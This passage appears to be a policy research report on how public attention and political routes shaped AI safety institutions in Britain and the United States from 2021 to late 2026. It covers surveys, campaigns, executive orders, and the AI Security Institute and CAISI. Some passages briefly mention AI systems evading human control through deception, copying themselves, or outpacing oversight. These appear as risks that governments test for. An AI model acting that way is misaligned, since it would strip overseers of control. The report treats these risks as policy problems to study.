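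A voter can also be very worried about AI and still choose a candidate because of prices or immigration. Trippenbach and colleagues report that when the Seismic Foundation asked people in the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland to name important problems, AI came below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Yet people who wanted more regulation of AI outnumbered those content with current rules by three to one. In the terms of Cobb, Ross and Ross, much of the general public has an opinion on AI that it would give to a pollster but not act on. Of these measurements, the ranking comes closest to testing whether AI is a voting issue, but it dates from well before the American midterm elections of November 2026, so it cannot show how much AI counted in them.

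Trippenbach and colleagues found a similar pattern in Google search data from August 2021 to September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low, peaking in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, published a statement by prominent figures on the risk of extinction. The Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 had little effect on searches. Searches for "AI regulation" remained near zero until August 2025, when news spread of a teenager's suicide that his family linked to a chatbot. Search data are volatile, as the researchers acknowledge, and they miss people who already know where to look. But they make it difficult to argue that widespread public interest in extinction forced governments to hold the summit.

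### Whether AI is becoming a party issue

An institution is more exposed to a change of government if its subject has become associated with one party. *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), a University of Wisconsin–Madison survey of 2,519 adults, found that American opinion on AI was not polarized in October 2025. *The Politics of AI* (Bloom and Makridis, 2026) found an early exception in views of how likely AI is to displace jobs. Supporters of the two parties did not differ measurably on this through 2025, but a gap of 4.2 percentage points had appeared by the first quarter of 2026.

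The gap is small and concerns jobs, so it doesn't show that opinion on catastrophic risk is dividing in the same way, but it does suggest that the bipartisan agreement of AI's first years may not last. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, examine the same process among lawmakers, using a survey of 129 state legislators. *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, a survey of 6,056 Americans and Canadians, finds that a significant part of the public sees AI as a threat that harms consumers and replaces workers. A party could try to win these people over, which is another reason to expect partisan division.

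### What moves people to act

The largest experiment on the question suggests that parties have had little to gain so far from making AI a political issue. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy between 10 October and 4 November 2024. They randomly assigned respondents to read either nothing or one of three statements about automation and AI by an invented politician. The politician promised growth and new jobs in the optimistic statement, warned of job losses and promised to protect workers in the pessimistic one, and combined the two messages in the balanced one.

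Among people who read none of the statements, 64 per cent wanted politicians to intervene and 45 per cent said they would sign one of three petitions on Change.org. Only 24 per cent knew that chatbots work by prediction. As expected, the pessimistic statement raised support for intervention by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0 points, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6 points.

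The optimistic statement reduced willingness to sign any petition by 3 points and the balanced statement by 3.5 points, while the pessimistic statement had no significant effect. Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicizing AI reduces mobilization, and suggest this helps explain why parties seldom campaign on it. That conclusion is broader than the result, because a campaign group that warns about AI would use something like the pessimistic statement, which did not reduce signing. However, that statement did not significantly increase signing either, even though it convinced some readers that government should act.

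Almost 43 per cent of the whole sample said they would sign a petition, but about 3 per cent did. Part of this gap may come from the design, because the link to the petition appeared only at the end of the survey. The researchers could not connect signatures to the statements people had read, so the 3-point drop applies only to stated willingness. In a follow-up of 2,991 respondents a couple of months later, the statements no longer had any detectable effect on policy preferences.

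All the statements concerned jobs and the economy, so the experiment did not test catastrophic risk. Trippenbach and colleagues tested it, though with a weaker design. On 20 and 21 October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans messages about AI and asked which would make them most and least likely to take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. The 18 messages covered six themes, with three messages on each, and each respondent answered 15 questions that each showed four messages. Jobs scored highest, followed by children. Existential risk scored lowest overall. It came last or second to last for most groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth of six.

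Weapons of mass destruction were a separate theme and scored better, though still modestly, with most of the support coming from the oldest respondents and Trump voters. This complicates the paper's conclusion that campaigners should lead with everyday harms instead of catastrophe, because the misuse of AI to make weapons is also a catastrophic risk. People may find such misuse easier to imagine than a loss of control, which has no precedent. A campaign that cannot attract an audience by talking about extinction might still attract one by talking about biological weapons, particularly among conservatives.

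The method forces respondents to choose between messages, so it measures the messages' relative appeal, not how many people each would persuade. Respondents also predicted their own behaviour, and the petition results show that such predictions are a poor guide to what people do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports experiments in which people conversed with an AI system, and finds no correlation between a message's effect on attitudes and its effect on behaviour. Attitudes changed mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while behaviour changed mostly among people who already did. For a campaign on catastrophic AI risk, how many people an advertisement makes slightly more worried may matter less than whether the few who were already worried act.

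Trippenbach and colleagues, who advocate public mobilization, suggest that concern about jobs and children could end up reducing catastrophic risk. Public anger over chatbots and children might lead governments to require safety testing before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers, and these measures could then be used against larger dangers. The researchers compare this with environmental policy, where separate campaigns on air quality and wildlife merged into a lasting agenda. They concede that governments could stop at age limits for chatbots, in which case the more popular cause would have displaced the original one, as Cobb, Ross and Ross warned. No experiment so far has tracked a demand from the message that provoked it to the law that resulted.

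### Why none of these designs observes an institution lasting

Short observation periods are one obstacle to linking attention with lasting institutions. Schiff's series covers three years, and Battiston and colleagues followed up after about two months. When attention peaks, the change of leadership that would test an institution may still be four or five years away.

A longer time series would not show whether attention produces lasting institutions, because these studies all measure messages, clicks, opinions or signatures. Downs expected agencies to outlast public interest, and an agency can also lose its powers while newspapers are still full of its subject. High attention may even do damage. Leicht argues in *Seductive Salience* that once an aspect of AI becomes politically prominent, the politics around it becomes volatile and loses touch with the merits of the policy. If so, public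 concern that helped to found an institution could later shift its mission towards whatever the public feared that year, and opinion polls would not record that shift.

In field experiments, researchers can send stories to some legislators and fact sheets to others, but they cannot assign one country to found its AI safety institute through a private adviser and another through a mass campaign, and then wait twenty years. Evidence on the routes has to come from comparing institutions that governments actually set up. To link attention with survival, a researcher would need to record every year how often legislators and newspapers mention an institution, who defends it at budget time, how many staff it has and what they work on. The records would need to run from its founding until the government has changed at least once.

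## United Kingdom: from advisers and a summit to a standing institute

Britain set up the first AI safety institute, so it has the longest record of what happens to such a body after its founders leave office. That record covers three years, three prime ministers and one change of governing party. Officials and ministers had written about catastrophic AI risk before any prime minister took it up, and campaigners in Parliament became important only later.

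### From a strategy paper to a summit

In September 2021 Boris Johnson's government published its National AI Strategy, a ten-year plan mostly about investment, skills and growth. In one passage ministers said they took seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", meaning a system that can do most of what people can do but pursues goals its makers did not intend. They asked officials to assess such risks but did not set up a body to work on them. ChatGPT would not be released for another fourteen months, and the subject got little public attention.

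On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training their most powerful models for six months. The British government did not take up the idea. In a white paper a week later, it asked existing regulators to apply five general principles to AI and proposed no new regulator. On 24 April ministers announced a Foundation Model Taskforce with an initial £100 million. They modelled it on the taskforce that had bought Britain's Covid vaccines, and wanted it mainly to help the country build and adopt large AI models safely.

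On 24 May Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Their joint statement listed risks ranging from disinformation and national security to "existential threats". On 7 June Sunak announced that Britain would host a summit on AI safety, and five days later he told a London technology conference that the same three companies would give the government early or priority access to their models. On 18 June the government put Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, in charge of the taskforce. He had warned in the Financial Times that April of a "race to God-like AI". By September the taskforce had "frontier" in its name and was working mainly on how to test the most capable models for dangers. Ministers had founded it to help build AI, and in under five months it had turned to looking for AI's risks, so a change of mission can also move an institution towards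 catastrophic risk.

On 26 October Sunak said the government would set up an AI Safety Institute, because companies should not mark their own homework, but that he would not rush to regulate. At Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration that acknowledged the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. Leading companies agreed to let governments test new models before release. The taskforce became the institute, the United States announced its own that week, and China later formed a counterpart body. The summit also commissioned a scientific review under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which grew into the International AI Safety Report.

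### Advisers, a leader or both

Several facts point to inside access. The 2021 passage came from within government. The people Sunak met in May 2023 ran companies that any rules would cover. His helpers came from a small circle. Hogarth and Matt Clifford both came from technology investment, and Clifford prepared the summit with the diplomat Jonathan Black. Henry de Zoete, a former ministerial aide turned entrepreneur, advised Sunak on AI.

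From June 2023 the pattern is closer to top-down mobilization. Sunak announced the summit himself, but he needed the American and Chinese governments to attend and the companies to open their models to testers, and he could not order them to do so. He made much less effort to rouse the British public, and in October he told people not to lose sleep over the risk of extinction. Google searches for the subject barely changed during the summit.

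Most likely, inside access put the issue on the formal agenda and Sunak's own efforts then turned it into an institution. It is less clear what shifted the government's priorities between 24 April and 7 June. Sunak may have summoned the company heads because he was already worried, or they and his advisers may have worried him. The case for outside initiation is weaker, because the March open letter helped make extinction a newspaper topic but the government never adopted the pause it proposed.

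Cheung (2025) argues in *Generative AI, generating crisis* that the release of well-known generative models in late 2022 and early 2023 produced a sense of crisis, and that the British government changed its approach in response to a framing of AI as a threat to humanity. The timing is consistent with this explanation, since the government announced the summit only ten weeks after its light-touch white paper. However, the explanation is compatible with both routes, because either an adviser or a prime minister can introduce a crisis framing.

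Critics attributed the government's concern about extinction to people linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Some of the movement's largest donors fund research on extinction from AI. *How Silicon Valley doomers are shaping Rishi Sunak's AI plans* (2023), Laurie Clarke's article for Politico, described these people's influence. The critics complained that talk of extinction drew attention away from present harms, such as biased software, and that it suited the largest companies, which can bear the cost of strict rules more easily than smaller rivals.

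Both complaints have reasonable replies. The government's discussion paper for the summit covered bias, disruption to jobs and disinformation as well as loss of control. The taskforce's advisory board included the head of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, as well as Bengio. Sunak declined to legislate, so the companies did not get licensing rules that might have shut out competitors. But voluntary testing left them free to stop cooperating, which may have suited them better than a licence would have. The critics' evidence of a small advisory circle supports classifying the British route as inside access, whether or not the advice was good.

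### A new government keeps the institute and postpones the law

Labour won the July 2024 general election, eight months after the institute opened. Its manifesto had promised binding regulation of the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. Peter Kyle, who became technology secretary, had also pledged during the campaign to put the institute on a statutory footing, according to *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (leticiagarcia, 2025). The writer, a policy adviser at the campaign group ControlAI, was surprised that Labour, then in opposition, had praised a government initiative and offered to strengthen it.

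Labour kept the institute but has not passed a law on the most powerful AI models. In the King's Speech of July 2024, which sets out the government's legislative programme, ministers said they would seek suitable legislation for developers of these models, but they named no AI bill. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed their plans to legislate, partly to stay in step with the Trump administration. By December 2026 the institute still had no statutory basis.

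On 14 February 2025 Kyle renamed it the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would focus on risks with security implications, such as help with chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The change removed one of the subjects that Sunak's critics cared about most, but the institute would still work on catastrophic misuse.

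In July 2026 Andy Burnham succeeded Keir Starmer as Labour prime minister and abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, the institute's parent, which Sunak had created three years earlier. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) lists the institute among the functions moving to the Cabinet Office, alongside a new AI Taskforce with a prime ministerial adviser. Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, reported that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, would attend Cabinet, but warned that responsibility for AI was now so dispersed that perhaps nobody would grasp the whole. The institute came out of this well, since it survived the abolition of its parent department and moved closer to the prime minister.

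### The summits change their subject

The summits kept less of their original purpose. At Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish plans for managing severe risks from their models, and several governments agreed to link their safety institutes in a network. France renamed the next meeting, held in Paris in February 2025, the AI Action Summit, and devoted much of it to investment, jobs and access to the technology. Britain and the United States declined to sign the final statement, which the British government said did too little on global governance and national security. The meeting in New Delhi a year later was called the AI Impact Summit.

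The Seoul summit, six months after Bletchley, had already dropped the word "safety" from its title, though severe risks were still a main subject. The summits have no permanent staff or treaty, and each host largely chooses the subject, so it was nobody's job to defend the original one. The bodies that the summits encouraged have fared better. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count organisations similar to the British institute in ten other countries, often set up with British help, and several national institutes use Inspect, the British institute's free software for testing models.

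### The withheld models

The institute's main weakness became visible on 24 September 2026, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until the American government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) attributes the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. The stated aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models. Anthropic had already held back Mythos 5.1, offering it only to some organisations in the United States. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model.

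The Trump administration then changed its mind. The Telegraph reported the reversal on 11 October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), and the next day the British government said the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, which is also the time between the two newspaper reports. The withholding had begun earlier in Anthropic's case, so that gap was probably somewhat longer.

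A statute would have solved only part of this problem. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, which would help if a company were merely reluctant. But it could not make an American company defy its own government, and the company might instead leave the British market or release its models there later. The institute's position therefore depends on American policy as well as on British ministers. The durability test largely misses this threat because its questions cover domestic law and elections.

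### ControlAI's campaign in Parliament

ControlAI works from outside government and puts much of its effort into private conversations with legislators. Between late 2024 and mid-May 2025, leticiagarcia briefed more than 70 of them, usually with a colleague. Just over a third sat in the House of Commons, a similar share in the House of Lords, and the rest in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. About 80 to 85 per cent were only somewhat familiar with AI. Most had few or no staff to study the subject, and many accepted a 45-minute briefing after a cold approach and several reminders.

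One in three of the legislators briefed agreed to support ControlAI's campaign publicly, which meant acknowledging a concern that AI poses an extinction risk and calling for regulation of the most advanced systems. That is a high rate for such a strongly worded statement, but people who accept a briefing are probably more open to the subject than those who ignore the emails. Signing also commits a legislator to little. In its full programme, ControlAI calls for much more: an independent regulator, licences for training large models, and bans on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and on systems that improve themselves.

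The campaign had grown by September 2026. On 8 September the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced an Artificial Superintelligence Bill, which would ban developing, deploying or operating superintelligent systems in the UK. He used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short case for a new law, though such bills seldom pass without government support. Three days later, in a letter published by ControlAI, more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to back the bill and to seek an international agreement during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that the signatories came from several parties and included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach.

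This campaign is mixed on the three questions used to sort cases. The group has no official position, as in outside initiation, but it tries to persuade decision makers first, as in inside access, and it uses a published letter and newspaper coverage to add pressure. It began after the issue was on the formal agenda, so it has worked to keep the issue there and to ask for more. Burnham put AI at the centre of the G20 presidency, as the letter had asked, but his plan is for safeguards and does not include a ban. Incidents and official warnings were pushing him the same way, so the campaign's share of the credit is uncertain.

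### What ministers offered and what they refused

Breese (2026) reports in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that by early autumn, AI agents from American companies had attacked government bodies in several countries, and an Anthropic researcher had resigned with a warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Narayan first responded that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence. He argued that the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it and that copyright law made training a frontier model illegal, so he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, thought this overstated the law. A developer who trains on unlicensed material risks a civil claim from the owners, which is not the same as a ban. Copyright law also does not address whether a model is dangerous.

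Within days the tone had changed. In a speech on 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) promised to "legislate wherever necessary" and compared the moment with 1833, when Britain created a factory inspectorate because earlier laws had achieved little without one. The comparison is awkward for the government because the factory inspectors had powers under an Act of Parliament, whereas the institute has the expertise but no Act giving it powers.

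The measures the Cabinet Office announced that day were mostly defensive. Ministers would extend two pilot projects that had used AI to help find and fix more than a thousand potential weaknesses in government systems. Officials would plan for AI agent incidents, which could spread faster than the emergencies governments usually prepare for. Ministers would also consider using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to protect essential services against AI risks, including loss of control. The bill's duties fall mainly on organisations that run hospitals, utilities and data centres, so the bill alone would do little to control how companies develop AI models.

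On 18 November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which has seven Labour members, two Conservatives and two Liberal Democrats, set out ten gaps in Britain's protection. Filling them would give the state most of a regulator's powers. Some of the gaps closely match things ministers had discussed.

| Gap identified by the committee | Ministers' position, October to December 2026 |
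|---|---|
| No statutory power to get access to models | Testing stays voluntary |
| No independent verification of safety claims | Sought through international agreement |
| No mandatory reporting of AI incidents | Under consideration for some incidents and near misses |
| No power to stop a dangerous model | An appeal to companies not to release systems they cannot control |

Eleven days later the institute's two directors, de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote a four-page letter to Burnham. It is a clear case of inside access, and one of the two had advised Sunak on the same subject in 2023. They stressed their uncertainty but believed that on the current course AI systems "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). They thought AI that improves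 itself without human involvement was much closer than it had been a few months before, and they found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems.

Burnham asked them to publish the letter and, on 30 November, used it before a committee of senior MPs to argue that humans must always keep control of AI. A private warning had led to top-down mobilization within a day. He had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind that weekend and planned to call OpenAI's, the same three companies that Sunak had consulted in 2023. He could also point to a recent cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions that he thought AI tools had enabled.

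The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out Burnham's proposals to chair a new Cabinet committee on AI and to use the G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on four principles: human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and public benefit. The institute would publish proposed international standards and offer its testing to other countries. Burnham also promised to pass the cyber security bill, but the one amendment he announced would only commit the government to review whether its own services should come under the new rules.

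In a BBC interview on 6 December, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a domestic law requiring independent testing of frontier models, saying Britain could lose access to technology developed overseas if it acted alone. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that Reynolds also thought one country could do only so much because developers were concentrated in the United States and China. Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*, notes that his refusal followed a week of warnings from Burnham and from MI6, the foreign intelligence service.

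Reynolds's argument has some force, because the September episode showed how quickly access can stop. But the institute lost access then even though no British law had provoked the companies or Washington, so avoiding legislation does not secure access. Whether a law would secure it depends on how much developers value the British market, which nobody has tested. An international compact would mean Britain did not have to act alone, but Britain does not host the G20 leaders until November 2027, and Burnham himself has said the world cannot wait that long.

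### The institute and the durability test

The institute's legal basis is weak. Burnham moved it between departments within days of taking office, and a successor could close it in much the same way. It cannot compel a company to do anything.

The institute's funding is generous but hard to separate from other spending. Burnham's office says the latest Budget added £500 million to the £200 million from the last Spending Review. It says the new money is for testing frontier models, cyber defences that use AI, and protecting public services such as schools and hospitals, but it gives no separate figure for the institute. A future minister could therefore move money from testing models to defending hospital computers without cutting the announced total.

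The institute has done best on survival. Sunak, its founder, lost office when it was eight months old, too soon for many companies or professions to depend on it, yet Labour kept it. This is evidence against the prediction that bodies founded by a leader are most at risk when that leader leaves. One explanation is that Labour had asked for stronger rules than Sunak's, so closing the institute would have looked like a retreat. Some businesses now also have a reason to defend it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe a British industry of testing and assurance firms that has grown up around the institute and the Bletchley summit, providing 12,500 jobs and contributing more than £1 billion a year to the economy.

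The institute also still works on catastrophic risk. It tests new models for dangerous abilities, and the directors' letter was largely about loss of control. Theory predicts that bodies founded through inside access will drift, but so far the institute has only dropped its work on bias, which was never part of catastrophic risk. It now faces newer pressures on its time. Burnham wants it to write international standards and test models for other countries. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want it to help British assurance firms win business, though they accept that this would need a political decision to widen its remit. According to Narayan, the institute has more than a hundred technical staff.

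## United States: federal action through executive orders

In September 2026, the White House kept new American models from Britain's institute by asking the companies, without needing an AI law. Most federal action on catastrophic AI risk has been informal or easy to undo. Presidents and departments have acted by order, announcement and agreement, while Congress has considered dozens of AI bills (Bullis 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). President Biden signed the most demanding federal measure, an executive order, on 30 October 2023, and President Trump revoked it less than fifteen months later. In the same week as Biden's order, the Commerce Department announced a small testing institute with no powers over anyone, which is still running under another name.

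### How the issue arrived in 2023

The companies building frontier models were among the first in Washington to raise the dangers of their own products. On 4 May 2023 Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, three weeks before Sunak held a similar meeting in London. On 16 May Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that the government should license the most powerful models. In July Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned the same subcommittee that within two or three years AI could help many more people carry out a biological attack. That month seven companies made promises to the White House, which were not legally binding, to let outside experts test models before release and to share information about risks.

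The Senate began with nine closed forums on AI, which Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, held between September and December 2023. Critics objected that senators were taking advice largely from executives who stood to profit (Lazzaro, 2023, *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*). Senators also heard from unions, civil rights groups, and researchers worried about loss of control. Schumer's group finished in May 2024 with a policy roadmap and left committees to write the bills.

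Biden acted by executive order without waiting for Congress. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), defined a class of large "dual-use foundation models" by the harm they could do, including catastrophic misuse and loss of control. A model could qualify by making it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, by enabling powerful cyberattacks, or by evading human control through deception.

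The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct private industry for national defence. It told the Commerce Department to require developers to report their training plans, their protections against theft of model weights, and their safety test results. Until the government published guidance on testing, developers had to include any results on biological weapons, on finding and exploiting software flaws, and on models copying themselves. They did not need the government's permission to build a model. The requirements at first covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, the figure California later used in SB 53. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was a thousand times lower.

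Federal action came mostly through inside access, followed by a president's decision. Altman and Amodei testified in public, but senators had invited them, and the companies already had the White House's attention. Researchers may also have had inside influence. Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, told an internal meeting that October that its analyses had informed "a key executive action expected from the White House next week". Matheny had reasons to tell staff that their work mattered, and his remark does not identify which parts of the order RAND influenced. But it fits the timing, and it describes a route that left almost no public trace.

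### The dispute over funded fellows

Politico reported the same month that Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. According to Lazzaro's summary, Schumer's three main allies on AI legislation, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had such a fellow working on AI or a closely related issue. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee that heard Altman and was planning a licensing bill, had a fellow who came directly from OpenAI. The arrangement is legal under a 1970 law that lets non-profits pay people to work in Congress and the executive branch.

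Much of this money passed through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which recruits and places fellows. Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, by the Washington Examiner's count, along with others in the executive branch. It began with $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy and received $11.8 million in 2023 from Good Ventures, another of the couple's organisations.

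Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called it a conflict of interest for fellows to work on policies in which their funder has a stake. The alleged conflict is partly commercial, since Open Philanthropy was an early backer of OpenAI, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy. Other critics told Politico that the network was steering Congress towards long-term risks and away from rules that would restrain technology firms immediately.

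Horizon replied that it takes no policy positions, does not select fellows by ideology and leaves their work to the offices that host them. Some fellows have published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI. Supporters can also point out that Congress has few experts of its own. An office without a technical adviser will probably accept a free one. Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, and Moran (2026), in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, wants it to reverse that loss.

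Horizon's reply is only partly convincing. A programme can change what an office works on without screening anyone, if the people who apply already share its funder's concerns. But a placement is proof of access and little evidence of results. Blumenthal's licensing plan never became law. Senator Jim Banks, who had hosted a fellow, introduced a bill on chip exports, but his office did not answer when the Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped. Five large technology companies spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, so the fellows were neither the only nor the largest paid influence in Washington. The charge of diversion does not fit Biden's order well, since much of it concerned discrimination, privacy and workers.

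The dispute has outlasted many of the fellowships. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, reported that the Trump administration was attacking effective altruism in September 2026 for spreading "doom" about AI, and that critics called the attacks a distraction from growing public concern. That month Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, made a similar charge against organisations that warn about AI. The suspicion may also shape legislation. ethanelasky (2026), in *On exporting agency to Washington, DC*, heard from people working on bills that some drafts would license outside evaluators only if they took no money from funders linked to the AI companies, or only if they were run for profit. Either rule could exclude some of the non-profits with the most experience of testing models.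 As Cobb, Ross and Ross would have expected, publicity brought the insiders opponents, but only after the policy was in place.

### What fell and what stayed after January 2025

The Republican platform had promised to revoke Biden's order, and Trump did so on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. Three days later he told his advisers to review everything agencies had done under it (text reproduced in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*). In February Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit, "I'm not here to talk about AI safety". Whittlestone's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested* uses the remark to illustrate how quickly governments had lost interest.

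The AI Safety Institute outlasted Biden's executive order because the order had not created it. The Commerce Department had set it up inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. Its first director left in February 2025. In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and gave it a mandate centred on national security and foreign AI. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 then recommended a long list of tasks for it, but the plan does not bind agencies.

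The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates that CAISI had about $15 million for fiscal year 2026. Two thirds came from Congress and the rest from a federal loan fund. IFP puts the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year, so the budget would pay for about 43, with nothing left for computing power or other staff. That is less than half the technical staff of Britain's institute. IFP estimates that a minimal CAISI would cost $26 million a year and one able to carry out all its tasks would cost $84 million.

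The 2026 spending agreement, as quoted by Federal Budget IQ, set aside "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI research but only "up to" $10 million for CAISI. The Commerce Department could therefore have spent less than $10 million on the centre without breaking Congress's instructions.

The administration instead asked to raise funding for CAISI, which Biden's officials founded, from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal 2027 (Gates and Szakal, 2026, *NIST Budget Update*). The laboratory budget of NIST, CAISI's parent agency, would fall by about 14 per cent, from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, had told a House hearing in January 2026 that CAISI could use more resources (FedScoop, 2026).

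Some work on catastrophic misuse continued elsewhere in the government. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, has tested since April 2024 whether Anthropic's models can help with nuclear and radiological weapons, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. The agency has its own statute, and AI testing became part of a mission that both parties support.

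### Why a body without a statute could survive

CAISI's lack of power probably helped it survive. Biden's order imposed duties on companies and had become a symbol of his approach to AI, so Republicans had something to gain by revoking it. The institute tested models only when companies agreed, so they had little reason to want it closed. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed testing agreements in August 2024, and by mid-2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI had made similar arrangements.

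CAISI was also useful to the new administration because its staff could measure the capabilities of Chinese models as easily as those of American ones. Lutnick's renaming of the centre let the administration treat this expertise as its own. The centre published critical evaluations of the Chinese company DeepSeek's models in September 2025 and May 2026, which suited a government that wanted other countries to buy American AI.

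CAISI's mission changed, but not completely. In March 2026, NIST listed the center's five areas of focus: spreading AI through the American economy, encouraging its adoption abroad, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries (NIST, 2026). Loss of control is not among them, although work on secure deployment could touch on it. The 2027 budget request includes testing for cyber, chemical and biological threats, so CAISI still works on catastrophic misuse, but as one of several tasks that serve American industry.

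This is close to what theory predicted for inside access, that an institution would survive but drift, though the route alone does not explain the outcome. Biden's order and the institute grew out of the same advice in the same months, and neither had its own statute, yet the order was revoked on the first day of the new presidency and the institute received a larger budget request. Their fates differed mainly because the order had powers and carried a president's name. Britain's institute also began through inside access and still covers loss of control, which suggests that the government in office has considerable influence on how far an institution drifts.

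### The June 2026 order

New models brought catastrophic risk back onto the White House agenda. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 soon afterwards. Both were much better than earlier models at carrying out large cyberattacks on their own. According to IFP, the government was unprepared. The White House hurriedly formed a multi-agency task force, the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank executives to an impromptu meeting, and weeks later the agency that defends critical infrastructure still had no access to Mythos. These releases were focusing events in Birkland's sense because of the harm they made possible.

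That month, the White House also pushed out CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked at Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the Department of War. Chris Fall, a former senior official at the Energy Department, replaced him.

People inside and close to the government then fought over the response. According to the Asia Society, the office of Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, played a large part in drafting an executive order, with contributions from the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Trump was due to sign a broader version on 21 May but postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects" of it. *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that he changed his mind after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology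 leaders. He signed a narrower text on 2 June. A few people with direct access to the president had weakened the order in under two weeks, and no public campaign on either side had mattered much.

The signed text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, differs from Biden's order on nearly every point about catastrophic risk.

| | Biden's order, October 2023 | Trump's order, June 2026 |
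|---|---|---|
| Dangers that define the models covered | Weapons, cyberattacks, evasion of human control | Cyberattacks |
| What developers must do | Report training plans, security measures and test results | Nothing; they may give the government early access |
| Who decides which models count | The Commerce Department, starting from a published threshold | The NSA's director, using classified tests |
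| Legal force on developers | The Defense Production Act | None; the text rules out using it to create licensing |

Participating developers can give the government a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners". Those partners receive models before the public does, so the 30 days may end some time before a public launch. The order also set up a Treasury-led clearinghouse to find and fix software flaws with the industry's help.

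The order is the first American framework for classified tests of frontier models, and the Asia Society sees it as a first step towards treating some models like strategic weapons. The society warns that a process built for cyber defence may miss biological weapons and loss of control. The order gives the main decision to the NSA and requires its drafters to consult NIST's director, but it never names CAISI. CAISI knows the most about testing models and has no power, while the agencies with power are not built for that work. The Asia Society calls this kind of mismatch an "expertise-authority gap".

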